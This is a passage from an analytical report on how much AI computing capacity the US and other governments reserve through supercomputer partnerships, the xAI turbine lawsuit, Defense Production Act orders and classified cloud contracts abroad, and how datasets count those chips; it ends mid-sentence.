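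Lux took longer than planned. Oak Ridge had expected to deploy it within about six months, but by July 2026 AMD expected the first funded projects to start in October. Lux entered the Top500 list of the world's fastest supercomputers in 14th place on November 16, and four days later *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (Amir, 2026) reported that it was live.

### Equinox and Solstice

The partnership at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, is far larger, and its terms are less clear. In October 2025 the Department of Energy, Argonne, Nvidia and Oracle announced two supercomputers, Equinox with 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs and Solstice with 100,000. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships* promises "shared investments and shared computing power between government and industry".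 It does not state the price, who will own the machines, or how computing time will be divided.

A Blackwell GPU has roughly 2.3 to 2.5 times the peak 8-bit speed of an H100, depending on the version. Equinox would therefore have about as much computing capacity as the hypothetical cluster, and Solstice about 10 times as much, or 230,000 to 250,000 H100-equivalents. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* puts Solstice's power needs at 200 megawatts, close to the 210 to 240 megawatts that 10 of the hypothetical clusters would draw.

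The share of Solstice's time that government researchers will receive has not been published. If they received half, as they do on Lux, they would have the equivalent of about 120,000 H100s. A fifth would give them fewer than 50,000.

Solstice's design may also have changed. In May 2026 gentic.news reported that the machine would use 100,000 Vera Rubin GPUs, the generation after Blackwell, citing a public talk by the energy secretary and an Nvidia executive. The same number of chips would provide much more computing power and probably need more than 200 megawatts.

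The same report described Equinox as "being stood up now", and NVIDIA (2025) had expected it to be available in the first half of 2026. But in June Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* still listed both machines as "in the planning stages", and in July the laboratory's computing facility described them as "still in early stages of development". Argonne may have been slow to update its website, but it does not appear to have announced the opening of either machine by early December.

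Oracle also agreed to give the department immediate access to Nvidia chips in its cloud while the partners built the new machines. Argonne did not say how many chips this included. The cloud access is ordinary rented capacity, and it could be the only computing the Argonne partnership has supplied so far.

| | Lux | Discovery | Equinox | Solstice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Unpublished | Presumably the Energy Department | Unpublished | Unpublished |
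| Funder | Energy Department and AMD; shares unpublished | Presumably mostly the Energy Department | Government and companies; shares unpublished | Government and companies; shares unpublished |
| Operator | Oak Ridge | Oak Ridge | Unpublished | Unpublished |
| Computing time | Half for the Genesis Mission, half for paying users | No company share confirmed | Shared; split unpublished | Shared; split unpublished |
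| Chips | 4,032 AMD MI355X | AMD MI430X; no count found | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell, possibly now Vera Rubin |
| Status in December 2026 | Running | Delivery due in 2028 | No opening announced | No opening announced |

### The weapons laboratories

The weapons laboratories have large machines of their own. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore in California, has about 44,500 AMD chips and runs classified simulations of nuclear weapons. HPE built it for the government under the purchase model. Each chip has about the same peak 8-bit speed as an H100, so El Capitan has more than four times the capacity of Lux by that measure.

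HPE will build two machines, Mission and Vision, for Los Alamos in New Mexico, using Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips. Mission is for classified work for the NNSA, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, and Vision is for unclassified research. Both appear to be government purchases, and neither Nvidia nor HPE has announced a right to use part of either machine. Los Alamos does not appear to have announced that either is running.

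Los Alamos added commercial AI to its classified computing before it added these machines. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network and shared it with researchers from Livermore and Sandia. OpenAI said its researchers with security clearances would help review how the laboratories used the model and advise on safety.

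At Los Alamos, the government has the chips and OpenAI supplied the model, whereas in an Amazon classified region the company owns the chips and the agency chooses what to run on them. Installing OpenAI's model added no reserved capacity because no company-owned hardware came with it.

Venado has 2,560 chips that each combine a processor with a GPU of the H100's generation, or roughly 2,560 H100-equivalents. That is more than the highest estimate for Maven's daily text processing on the top-secret network. However, researchers also use Venado for scientific simulations, and the laboratories have not published how much of its time goes to OpenAI's models.

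The NNSA can also run some of its work on Amazon's hardware through its 2026 cloud environment with AWS. Large weapons simulations suit a supercomputer such as El Capitan, whose fast network lets thousands of chips work on one problem. A cloud is more convenient for office software, data storage and smaller jobs.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order on November 24, 2025, about four weeks after the Oak Ridge and Argonne announcements. The order required the energy secretary to build a platform combining the national laboratories' supercomputers with secure cloud computing, AI models, scientific data and automated laboratories. The mission's aims include energy, national security and what Oak Ridge National Laboratory calls "discovery science".

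The secretary had 90 days to identify the available computing resources, including those of industry partners, and 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one scientific problem. The order asked the department to find partners with advanced AI, data, computing or scientific expertise. It suggested joint research agreements and partnerships at the laboratories' shared facilities, and called for rules on security and ownership of the results.

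The Genesis Mission order neither required companies to supply chips nor set an amount of computing for them to provide, and it made the work subject to available appropriations. In December 2025 the Department of Energy announced collaboration agreements with 24 organizations, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. An agreement to collaborate does not reserve hardware, so those companies' data centers do not count as Genesis Mission capacity.

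By July 2026 the program had much more money behind it. The headline of Burt (2026), *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*, puts the department's effort at $5 billion. Estimating how many chips that would buy requires knowing how much would go to hardware rather than research, data or staff.

One part of the platform, the American Science Cloud, will connect the department's computers and experimental facilities with partner institutions. According to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission*, researchers will be able to train AI models and run simulations across several sites. A materials scientist could use a computer at one laboratory to analyze an experiment done at another. That computer might be Lux, which AMD helped fund, or Frontier, which the government bought.

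### Private data centers on Energy Department land

Like the Army and Air Force, the department is also offering land to companies. In April 2025 it identified 16 possible sites for AI data centers and said it wanted them operating by the end of 2027. That July it selected four: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation, the Paducah site in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Paducah is a former uranium enrichment plant. Savannah River processes nuclear materials, including some for weapons.

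Under this plan, private developers would pay for, own and run the data centers and the power plants that supply them, and could sell the computing to commercial customers. The department would provide land that often already has roads and power lines nearby, and the department's presence might make permits easier to get.

As on the Army's bases, the government would get computing capacity only if a lease or a separate contract reserved some for it. A private data center on the Oak Ridge Reservation could be many times larger than Lux and still provide no computing capacity to the government.

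### The case for sharing

The department's main argument for partnerships is speed. Lux went from announcement to operation in about 13 months, while Discovery, announced the same day, will take at least two years to be delivered. Without Lux, the department's AI researchers would have to wait for Discovery or compete for time on older machines.

The comparison overstates the speed advantage of partnerships, though. AMD already had the chips for Lux when the partners announced it, whereas Discovery needs chips that were still in development. Discovery must also handle huge simulations that require high-precision arithmetic and a specially designed network. The government might also have been able to buy a small cluster with existing chips quickly. Equinox, another partnership machine, missed its original date of early 2026.

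Cost is a stronger argument. At Epoch AI's figure for building and equipping data centers, Solstice would cost about $6.6 billion with Blackwell chips. The Energy Department program that pays for the big civilian supercomputers has had a budget of roughly $1 billion a year, so it could not buy a machine like Solstice without a large increase from Congress. The Pentagon is seeking such an increase for its AI Arsenal. If companies pay most of the cost, researchers could use part of a machine that the department could not afford alone.

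Companies gain a site with power, experienced operators and scientists who will test their hardware on difficult problems. AMD can also show potential customers a large working system. These benefits help explain why a chipmaker would fund a machine at a government laboratory, even if it could earn more by selling the chips elsewhere.

### Competition, priority and accountability

A company that helps fund a national machine may gain an advantage over its competitors. Scientists who spend years adapting software to AMD's chips may find it expensive to switch to Nvidia's, so the next purchase could favor AMD. The Department of Energy has reduced this risk by working with AMD at Oak Ridge and Nvidia at Argonne. This helps smaller chipmakers less, because they may not be able to contribute hundreds of millions of dollars to take part.

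Access to a supercomputer is harder to manage when some of its time belongs to paying customers. In 2020 the department was able to give coronavirus researchers time on its supercomputers quickly because it controlled nearly all of their hours. Paid projects on Lux can last up to five years. If an urgent government project needed the whole machine, Oak Ridge might have to delay work that customers had paid for. No public rule appears to settle who would have priority.

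Without the financial terms, it is also difficult to judge whether the public is getting a good deal. Suppose a shared machine costs $400 million and the government receives half the computing time, a share worth $200 million. The government would get a 50 percent discount if it contributed $100 million, but would overpay by $100 million if it contributed $300 million, including the building and electricity. If the department published its contributions, Congress could compare them with the price of buying a smaller machine outright. For Lux, the department has published only the split of computing time. It has not published the split for Solstice, more than a year after announcing the project.

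## Government claims on data centers it neither owns nor rents

No published agreement gives the US government the use of any chips at Colossus 2, the Memphis data center that xAI uses for its Grok models. In June 2026, partly because the military uses Grok, the Justice Department asked a federal court to end a pollution lawsuit that threatened the site's power supply. The department was trying to protect computing capacity that a company owns and controls. The Defense Production Act of 1950 goes further, allowing the government to require a company to serve it ahead of other customers.

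### The lawsuit over xAI's turbines

xAI, now part of SpaceX, generates electricity for Colossus 2 with gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. It brought them in during 2025 to supplement the site's grid connection, according to Latitude Media. That July, Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company that it needed no air permits. The regulator considered the turbines mobile, because each sat on a trailer, and temporary, because each would stay less than 12 months, as Stan reported in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (2026).

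The NAACP, a civil rights organization, disagreed and sued xAI and a subsidiary on April 14, 2026, under the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens take polluters to court. Its complaint described at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts. Katherine Lin (2026) reported in *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* that 69 were in use.

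The NAACP wants the court to stop the turbines "unless and until" xAI gets permits, and to impose fines of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. In May it also asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the turbines while the case continues.

A lot of computing could depend on the outcome. All 495 megawatts could power about 20 clusters like the hypothetical 10,000-chip one, or nearly half a million H100-equivalents.

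### The Justice Department's request

In the U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), filed on June 15, government lawyers asked to join the case as a plaintiff, on the same side as the NAACP, and then end it permanently. They needed to be a plaintiff for the plan to work:

1. The Clean Air Act lets the federal government join a citizen suit at any time.
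2. Court rules let a plaintiff drop a case before the defendant has answered the complaint.
3. Once the government had joined, its lawyers argued, it could therefore drop the whole case, including the NAACP's claims.

The department argued that the Act gives the government the leading role in enforcement, so citizens cannot seek penalties that officials have chosen to forgo. It also argued that collecting fines for the US Treasury is an executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president.

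*A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*, an analysis from Harvard's environmental and energy law program, found no earlier case in which the government had joined a citizen suit against a private company and argued that the court must dismiss it. The NAACP replied to the government that the Act lets only the administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) intervene. The administrator, Lee Zeldin, then backed the motion, according to Kanu and Wittenberg's *EPA Joins DOJ’s Legal Defense of Musk’s xAI*.

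### What the Pentagon's AI chief told the court

In a statement attached to the motion, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security". He said Grok was one of only four proprietary models that could support national security work, and one of three suitable for critical missions on both Secret and Top Secret networks.

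Stanley said Grok had helped US forces strike 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the war with Iran. Terrill noted that Stanley did not explain how operators used Grok in the strikes. The military's Maven platform was also running Claude at the time, so the number of targets is weak evidence of what either model contributed.

His argument about Colossus 2 was that if the lawsuit shut the power plant, xAI would lose capacity to train and develop future versions of Grok. The military would then have worse tools and could fall behind its adversaries.

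When Stanley warned of "limited reserve compute capability", he seems to have meant spare capacity at xAI. In the passages that the Justice Department quoted, he did not say that xAI had set aside any chips for the military.

The department did not ask the court to weigh this evidence. Its lawyers wrote that the government's reasons "do not dictate whether this Court should dismiss this case". Under their theory, the government could have ended the suit regardless of what the turbines powered.

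### What Judge Brown decided

At a conference in August, Judge Debra Brown of the Northern District of Mississippi said she intended to deny dismissal. The government treated the lack of a written ruling as a refusal and appealed on September 18. On October 12, while a request to pause the case was pending, xAI told the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, that the military relied on Grok for targeting. The court declined to pause the case.

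In her written order of October 19, Brown held that the EPA administrator could join the case but could not end it alone. She wrote that Congress had given enforcement officials one way to block a citizen suit, by bringing and diligently pursuing their own case. The EPA had brought no case against xAI. Brown also found the government's appeal premature because her August remarks were not a ruling, and she found its national security reasons irrelevant to the motion, according to Moltzen (2026), in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*.

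Four days later the Justice Department filed a claim against the NAACP in the same lawsuit. It asked Brown to declare that the government has a right to dismiss the case and that the suit "cannot proceed against the objection of the United States". Most of the reasoning was familiar, but the claims about the military were stronger. In June the department had said the turbines powered AI innovation that "supports" military operations. In October it called that innovation "essential", according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026).

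On October 30 Brown denied xAI's own motion to dismiss. She ruled that the NAACP had the right to sue and that citizen suits do not take over the president's power to enforce the law. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes her as writing that the plaintiffs "sue on their own behalf, in their own name". She also rejected the idea that the turbines were exempt because they were mobile. The state regulator had told xAI that they were exempt, but its opinion did not bind the court.

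| Question | What officials or xAI asserted | What the court had decided by the end of October |
|---|---|---|
| May the government join the suit? | Yes | Yes, through the EPA administrator |
| May it end the suit alone? | Yes | No |
| Are the turbines exempt as "mobile"? | Yes | No |
| Has xAI broken the Clean Air Act? | No; the turbines comply with state rules | Not decided |
| Would a shutdown harm national security? | Yes | Not decided |

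Earthjustice, which represents the NAACP, listed no later ruling on its case page, *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, as of November 22. Neither xAI nor the government appears to have announced a new appeal by early December, and Brown does not appear to have ruled on the preliminary injunction or the government's claim against the NAACP.

### From one model to a whole data center

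Stanley argues from the military's use of one model that the entire site where xAI would train that model's successors should be protected. The first part of the argument is sound, because a deployed copy of a model grows outdated, as the D.C. Circuit said of Claude, and a supplier that cannot train new models will soon have nothing to offer the Pentagon.

The military's share of Grok's use is also a poor measure of its interest. The highest estimate for Maven's daily text processing, 1,600 H100s, is less than half a percent of what the turbines could power, but a developer needs a large cluster to train a leading model regardless of how many people use it. If the military version of Grok is an adaptation of the commercial one, xAI cannot separate the military's share of the training from the rest.

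The small number of suppliers also supports Stanley's case. By his count, only three models were suitable for the most sensitive work, and the department was already removing Claude from its systems. Losing Grok's future versions would leave the department more dependent on the remaining developers.

The argument is much weaker as a reason to keep every turbine running. Shutting the Southaven plant would not switch off the copies of Grok on classified networks, because they can answer questions without Colossus 2.

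xAI would not necessarily lose the whole data center either. Colossus 2 has a grid connection, and the NAACP asked the court to stop the turbines only until xAI met the permit requirements. Permanent turbines with permits are on the way, although they are late, and the state has let some of the temporary ones run for five extra months.

If an injunction halved the site's power and training slowed in proportion, a run that takes three months at full power would deliver the new model three months late. xAI could shorten the delay by running fewer commercial jobs or renting chips elsewhere. The department might still find a three-month delay serious, particularly during a war, but it could use another developer's model in the meantime. It replaced Claude in all of Maven's work within months.

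To judge the harm, a court would need to know how much of Colossus 2 the next military version requires, how much power the grid can supply and how long a permit would take. The government's filings, as quoted, included none of these figures. Stanley was also writing to support the government in a lawsuit, and nobody appears to have tested his claims at a hearing.

The argument also has no obvious limit. OpenAI, Google and Nvidia all have agreements to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks. If supplying one model to the military is enough to protect the site that trains its successors, the same reasoning covers most of the largest AI data centers in the United States and their power plants, even if the government buys no computing there.

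Winning the Southaven case would not have given the Pentagon any computing capacity either. The government asked for xAI's power to stay on, which xAI also wanted, so the case is poor evidence that officials could direct the company's chips against its wishes. The military's interest in Colossus 2 does not make any of it reserved capacity.

### Priority-rated orders

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War. Title I lets the president require companies to accept national defense orders and fill them before other work, even if they would prefer to serve someone else. The Act covers services and facilities as well as goods, so it can apply to rented computing.

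The Defense Department places priority-rated orders under Commerce Department regulations called the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. Most have a "DO" rating, which legally puts them ahead of all unrated orders. A few of the most urgent programs have a "DX" rating, which puts their orders ahead of DO orders. The Defense Department places hundreds of thousands of rated orders a year, mostly for routine military supplies.

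Suppose a cloud company has rented all 10,000 chips in the hypothetical cluster to a start-up, and the department wants 2,000 of them for 90 days. The order would work like this:

1. A contracting officer sends the company an order with a DO rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the regulations apply.
2. The company has 15 working days to accept or reject it. If it normally sells this service and can deliver on time, it generally has to accept.
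3. If it has no spare chips, it takes 2,000 away from the start-up.
4. The department pays the company's usual price. At a hypothetical $5 per chip-hour, the bill would be $21.6 million.

The start-up might sue for breach of contract, but the Act protects a company from damages that result from complying with a rated order. A company that willfully refuses a valid order commits a crime, but the maximum fine is only $10,000. Individuals can also face up to a year in prison.

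The company must reject an order if it cannot meet the delivery date, and must tell the department the earliest date it could deliver. It may reject an order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for a service it does not provide.

| | Ordinary contract | Priority-rated order |
|---|---|---|
| Can the company refuse? | Yes, before it signs | Only on limited grounds |
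| Who is served first? | Depends on each customer's contract | The government, ahead of unrated orders |
| Price | Whatever the two sides agree | No higher than for a comparable unrated order |
| Ownership of the chips | Stays with the company | Stays with the company |

The two can overlap, because a contracting officer can put a rating on a contract that the company signed willingly, so a rating alone does not prove that the government forced anyone to sell. The rating matters when the company runs short of capacity and has to choose between customers.

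### What a rated order could do for classified computing

A rated order would not make the start-up's 2,000 chips suitable for Secret data, because they would still be in a public cloud. The department could use them for unclassified work, such as training a model on public data, but it could not immediately move an intelligence system onto them.

The order might be more useful further up the supply chain. A company that accepts a rated order must pass the rating to its own suppliers for the items it needs to fill that order. If Amazon had a rated order to expand a Secret region, Nvidia would have to put the chips for it ahead of commercial sales. The same could apply to transformers and generators. New hardware would still take months to install and approve, but the department would not have to wait behind commercial buyers to get it.

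The regulations also provide for a "set-aside", in which the government requires a company to hold back capacity for rated orders that have not yet arrived. A set-aside would be the closest the government could come to reserving capacity without the owner's consent. However, before the president can control the general distribution of a product in the civilian market, he must find that it is scarce and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot meet its needs any other way without seriously disrupting that market.

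The Justice Department did not rely on the Defense Production Act in its June motion. An order for training capacity under the act would have required the Pentagon to state what it wanted from xAI and when, and to pay for it. By asking the court to dismiss the lawsuit, the government could cite the military's needs without specifying them.

### The Act's legal status and its use for AI

Most of the Act's powers are temporary, including the authority for rated orders. Congress's last long renewal, passed in 2018, ran until September 30, 2025. A rated order placed in December 2026 would therefore need a later extension that was still in force, which can't safely be assumed without checking the current statute. Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic in February 2026, which suggests that the Pentagon believed it had the power then.

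The military would still have some priority after a lapse. The Selective Service Act separately provides for urgent military orders, but it covers "articles or materials", which fits a purchase of chips much better than a rental of computing time.

The clearest use of the Defense Production Act for AI was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023. It required companies to report on their most powerful models and largest computing clusters. A cluster qualified if its machines were in one data center, had fast enough connections and could together perform 10²⁰ operations per second at their peak. That is about 50,000 H100 chips running at their top 8-bit speed. Owners had to disclose each cluster's location and total computing power.

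President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. It had let the government learn where the chips were but had not given it the right to use them.

No public record appears to show a rated order forcing a cloud company to take AI chips away from a commercial customer. Some cloud or hardware orders may well have ratings, because routine ratings are so common in defense purchasing, but a rating would mean little unless the company had to displace another customer to fill the order.

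Hegseth's threat against Anthropic went further than an order for computing time would have, because he wanted Claude without the company's limits. A cloud company that rents out chips would struggle to argue that it does not provide computing time. Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold an unrestricted version of Claude and that the Act did not oblige it to create one. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk instead, so no court had to decide whether the Act can force a developer to change its model.

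## Reserved clouds in other countries

Australia, Britain and NATO have also reserved cloud capacity for classified work, but they bought it from the American companies Amazon and Google. The suppliers must follow US law as well as the customer's. US authorities could demand data from a supplier or forbid it to serve the customer, and the supplier could also decide to end the service itself.

A foreign customer may have to wait longer for new hardware, because suppliers must fill the Pentagon's priority-rated orders before unrated ones. Australia and Britain can ask the Pentagon for ratings on their own defense orders, but US officials decide whether to grant them.

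### Australia

In July 2024 Australia announced that it would spend at least A$2 billion (US$1.3 billion, according to Breaking Defense, 2024) over a decade on a Top Secret cloud from Amazon. Amazon will set up the cloud in Australia for the military and the country's 10 intelligence agencies. The Australian Government said the cloud would also make it easier to work with the United States, so its reliance on an American supplier was partly deliberate.

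The announcement did not give the number of chips. US$1.3 billion would buy about 34 megawatts of IT power, or two of the hypothetical clusters, at Epoch AI's figure for the cost of building and equipping data centers. The money also has to cover staff, storage and ordinary servers for 10 years, so the AI capacity is probably much smaller.

Microsoft was also a candidate, alongside Amazon, to build high-security data centers for Australia's Office of National Intelligence. It negotiated for about 18 months, then pulled out in 2022, according to Capital Brief.

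Australia added a second supplier in December 2025, when its defense department signed a "Deed of Standing Offer" with Google for an air-gapped cloud. A standing offer sets terms for later orders, much as JWCC does, so the signing does not show how much computing the department has bought. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) said the details would remain "strictly confidential".

### Britain

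Britain's intelligence agencies signed a contract with Amazon in 2021 to host classified material and expand their use of AI. The Financial Times revealed the deal that October. GCHQ, which intercepts communications, led the purchase for itself, the domestic security service MI5 and the foreign intelligence service MI6. *Amazon signs deal with British spy agencies to boost use of AI* (Bhalla, 2021) reports that the defense ministry can also use the system in joint operations. Neither GCHQ nor Amazon would comment.

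GCHQ's cloud contract with Amazon is worth £500 million to £1 billion, by an outside estimate. The agency had wanted a British supplier but decided that none could match Amazon, according to AFP's *UK spy chiefs seal cloud data deal with Amazon* (2021). Data Center Dynamics reported that the data stays in Amazon data centers in Britain. Amazon reportedly cannot read it.

In September 2025, Britain's defense ministry agreed to pay Google £400 million for a cloud built on the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud. Defense intelligence staff will use it to share classified information with partners, especially the United States. Google Cloud (2025) said it would hire a team in Britain to manage the technology.

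In *Security delivered for working people as UK-US ties strengthened*, the UK Government promised that the ministry's data would remain "under direct UK control". The promise covers data, but neither the ministry nor Google has said who owns the servers, and Google's employees will run at least part of the system.

### NATO

NATO's communications agency bought the same Google product in November 2025 for its Joint Analysis, Training and Education Centre, which studies the lessons of Russia's war against Ukraine. Breaking Defense reported that the center is in Bydgoszcz, Poland. Google Cloud (2025) described the contract only as "multi-million-dollar" and said installation would take place in the following months.

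The Google Distributed Cloud system for NATO will be on NATO's own premises, according to Constellation Research's *NATO to deploy Google Distributed Cloud*. Google says NATO will keep "operational controls" over it, but neither Google nor NATO has published who owns the hardware or how many AI chips it includes.

Amazon also has a much looser form of NATO approval. In September 2026 it became the first cloud company cleared to handle "NATO Restricted" information, the alliance's lowest classification, in every member state. The approval covers Amazon's 15 ordinary regions in NATO countries, according to *AWS becomes the first cloud provider cleared for NATO Restricted work* (Stanciuc, 2026). Commercial customers also use those regions, so counting them as reserved for NATO would be a large error, even though defense ministries may now put some classified work there.

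### What US law could reach

The CLOUD Act of 2018, the main US law on data abroad, requires an American cloud company that receives a valid legal order to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", even if the data is in another country. A US court can therefore order such a company to hand over British data it holds in Britain.

The company's access to the data matters more than where the data is stored. If the customer holds the only encryption keys, the company can hand over only files it cannot read. If the system is also air-gapped, the company may have no way to copy those files from outside. US sanctions are a separate risk because they can forbid American companies to serve a foreign customer, even one whose data they cannot read.

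| Arrangement | Value | Owner of the hardware | Operator | Location | What a US order to the company could affect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Top Secret cloud | At least A$2 billion | Presumably Amazon | Presumably Amazon | Australia | Support, updates and any data Amazon can read |
| British intelligence | Estimated £500 million to £1 billion | Presumably Amazon | Presumably Amazon | Britain | Support and updates; reportedly no readable data |
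| British defense ministry | £400 million | Unpublished | Google team in Britain, at least in part | Britain | Support and updates |
| NATO | Millions of dollars | Unpublished | Unpublished | NATO premises, presumably in Poland | Support and updates |
| Israel's Nimbus | About $1.2 billion | Amazon and Google | Amazon and Google | Israel | Data and live services |

The three Australian and British contracts with known or estimated values are small compared with Amazon's plans for US agencies. Even with the highest estimate for the British intelligence deal, they total about $3.2 billion. If all of that went to AI data centers, it would pay for about 85 megawatts, compared with the 1,300 megawatts Amazon plans in the US.

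### Israel's Nimbus contract

Israel tried to address foreign control of its government cloud through the contract. In 2021 it chose Amazon and Google to supply cloud services to its government under the Nimbus program, worth 4 billion shekels (about $1.2 billion). The companies had to keep the data inside Israel, according to The Times of Israel's *Google, AWS win $1.2 billion Israel tender for cloud services*. A finance ministry lawyer said at the time that the terms would prevent the companies from shutting down services in response to a boycott.

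Leaked documents later showed that Google and Amazon are not allowed to restrict how Israel uses their products, even if that use breaks their terms of service, according to an investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian that The Wire republished.

The contract also has a "winking mechanism" for foreign legal demands. If a foreign court orders one of the companies to hand over Israeli data and keep the order secret, the company must send Israel a payment whose amount matches the telephone code of the country that received the data, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1). If that payment would also break the law, the company pays 100,000 shekels within 24 hours, The Jerusalem Post reported. The Guardian cited a legal opinion that the arrangement circumvents US and European secrecy rules. Both companies deny evading their legal obligations.

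These terms protect Israel's access, but they aren't known to reserve a specific number of chips. The Government of Israel describes Nimbus as a framework for "public cloud services", and businesses can also rent computing in the companies' Israeli cloud regions. Google has said the contract is "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads", according to KQED.

The Israeli military appears to have uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data center near Tel Aviv in early 2024 for facial recognition. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF uploaded 3.5 million Palestinian photos to Amazon servers, report claims* summarizes the Guardian investigation that reported this. Amazon said it had no "visibility" into what customers run. A military can therefore use an ordinary commercial region without reserving capacity, and perhaps without the owner knowing what it is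 used for.

### Microsoft cuts off an Israeli unit

Microsoft had bid for Nimbus and lost, so it was not bound by those terms. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's standard terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians.

The company began a review nine days later. It searched its own records, including accounts, internal documents and emails, but did not read the unit's files. The records supported parts of the report by showing that Israel's defense ministry was using Azure storage in the Netherlands and some AI services. In September Microsoft disabled "specified" subscriptions, according to *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, an email to employees from the company's president, Brad Smith. Microsoft's cybersecurity work for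 Israel continued.

Microsoft's decision to stop some services to an Israeli military unit is good evidence that a cloud company can keep operational control over capacity that a foreign military uses. Microsoft chose which services to stop and stopped them without Israel's consent. The unit had been deciding what to store and analyze, but it could do so only while Microsoft kept its accounts open.

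The Microsoft case is weaker evidence that a cutoff can stop the work itself. Unit 8200 seems to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, weeks before Microsoft acted. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to use Amazon's cloud next, according to a Guardian report quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. If the Nimbus terms cover that data, Amazon's contract would forbid it from cutting the unit off as Microsoft did.

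### Why an air gap makes a cutoff harder

Microsoft could disable the subscriptions remotely because it runs Azure's management plane. A fully disconnected cloud has its own copy of the management plane inside the closed network. Google could not cut off the NATO center remotely because it has no connection to it.

It could still do three things, all of them slower or more difficult:

- Employees or contractors with access to the site could shut the system down from inside. NATO would presumably control the doors and could keep them out.
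- Google could stop sending software updates and newer AI models. The existing ones would go on working, with a growing number of unrepaired security flaws.
- It could withhold spare parts and technical help. If 5 percent of the chips in the hypothetical cluster failed each year, 9,500 of the 10,000 would still work after 12 months.

An air gap also makes misuse harder to discover. Microsoft found evidence of misuse in its records of how much storage and AI the Israeli ministry had used. On a disconnected system, the company would see those records only if the customer shared them, so it might not learn of the misuse.

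The protection is weaker where the company's own staff run the machines, as Amazon's presumably will in Australia. The Australian government could reduce the risk by requiring those staff to be Australian citizens and writing penalties into the contract, but it has not published such terms.

### Which country the chips count toward

Suppose Amazon put the hypothetical cluster in Australia's Top Secret cloud. A dataset organized by owner would list it under Amazon, and one that grouped owners by home country would count it as American. A dataset organized by location would count it as Australian, if its analysts could locate the data center. None of these datasets would show that only Australian agencies could use the chips.

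Whether capacity is counted by owner or by location matters most for smaller countries. The American-owned cluster in Australia is too small to noticeably change the American total, but it could be a significant part of what the Australian government can use. An analyst who counted American capacity by owner and Australian capacity by location would count the cluster twice.

Sometimes a reserved cloud involves three countries. Israel's Unit 8200, for example, kept files in the Netherlands on an American company's servers. NATO's system is even harder to assign to a single country, because its user is an alliance of 32 countries.

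### China

In China, the owner, the user and the site are mostly in the same country, so the usual difficulty is instead telling state, private and military computing apart.

The Chinese state has openly built a great deal of computing capacity, but this is not evidence of military use. Since 2022, a national program called "Eastern Data, Western Computing" has directed data centers to eight regional hubs. Local governments have also built AI computing centers, often with private suppliers such as Huawei. Wuhan opened one in 2021 that uses Huawei chips and serves businesses, universities and research institutes. The three largest telecom companies are state-owned and rent computing to commercial customers.

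Private ownership does not show that a data center is for civilian use either. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined Chinese military purchase records from 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI equipment. Most of the suppliers were private technology companies rather than traditional state-owned arms makers. But the contracts were for products such as autonomous vehicles and software for analyzing intelligence, so they provide little evidence of whether the military uses private companies' data centers.

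The same caution applies to AI models. In June 2025 a US official told Reuters that DeepSeek, a private Chinese developer, appeared more than 150 times in purchase records of the Chinese military and its suppliers. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a military unit can run the models on its own chips without using any of the company's.

Chinese law gives the state strong claims on private hardware. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to assist intelligence work, and a 2010 law lets the government requisition civilian resources during a national defense mobilization. The United States can also compel companies to serve it under the Defense Production Act, but Anthropic sued the Pentagon and won one of its two cases, which a Chinese company would have little chance of doing.

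Estimating China's reserved capacity would require information on contracts that give the military exclusive use of particular machines, and no public list of such contracts appears to exist. Ownership data cannot replace that information, especially since Epoch AI groups Chinese owners into a single category.

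## How capacity datasets count reserved chips

Suppose Amazon buys an Nvidia GPU and installs it in its Secret-East region, where only federal agencies and approved contractors can use it. Epoch AI's Chip Owners data would count the GPU as Amazon's. Epoch AI's Chip Users data would probably omit it, because that data covers five AI developers and no government. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) presents an older dataset that sorts large AI systems into public, private and mixed. The GPU's cluster would count as private, but only if the researchers had found out about it.

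### How the GPU becomes Amazon's

Epoch AI does not trace individual chips. It starts with what chipmakers sell and works toward the buyers:

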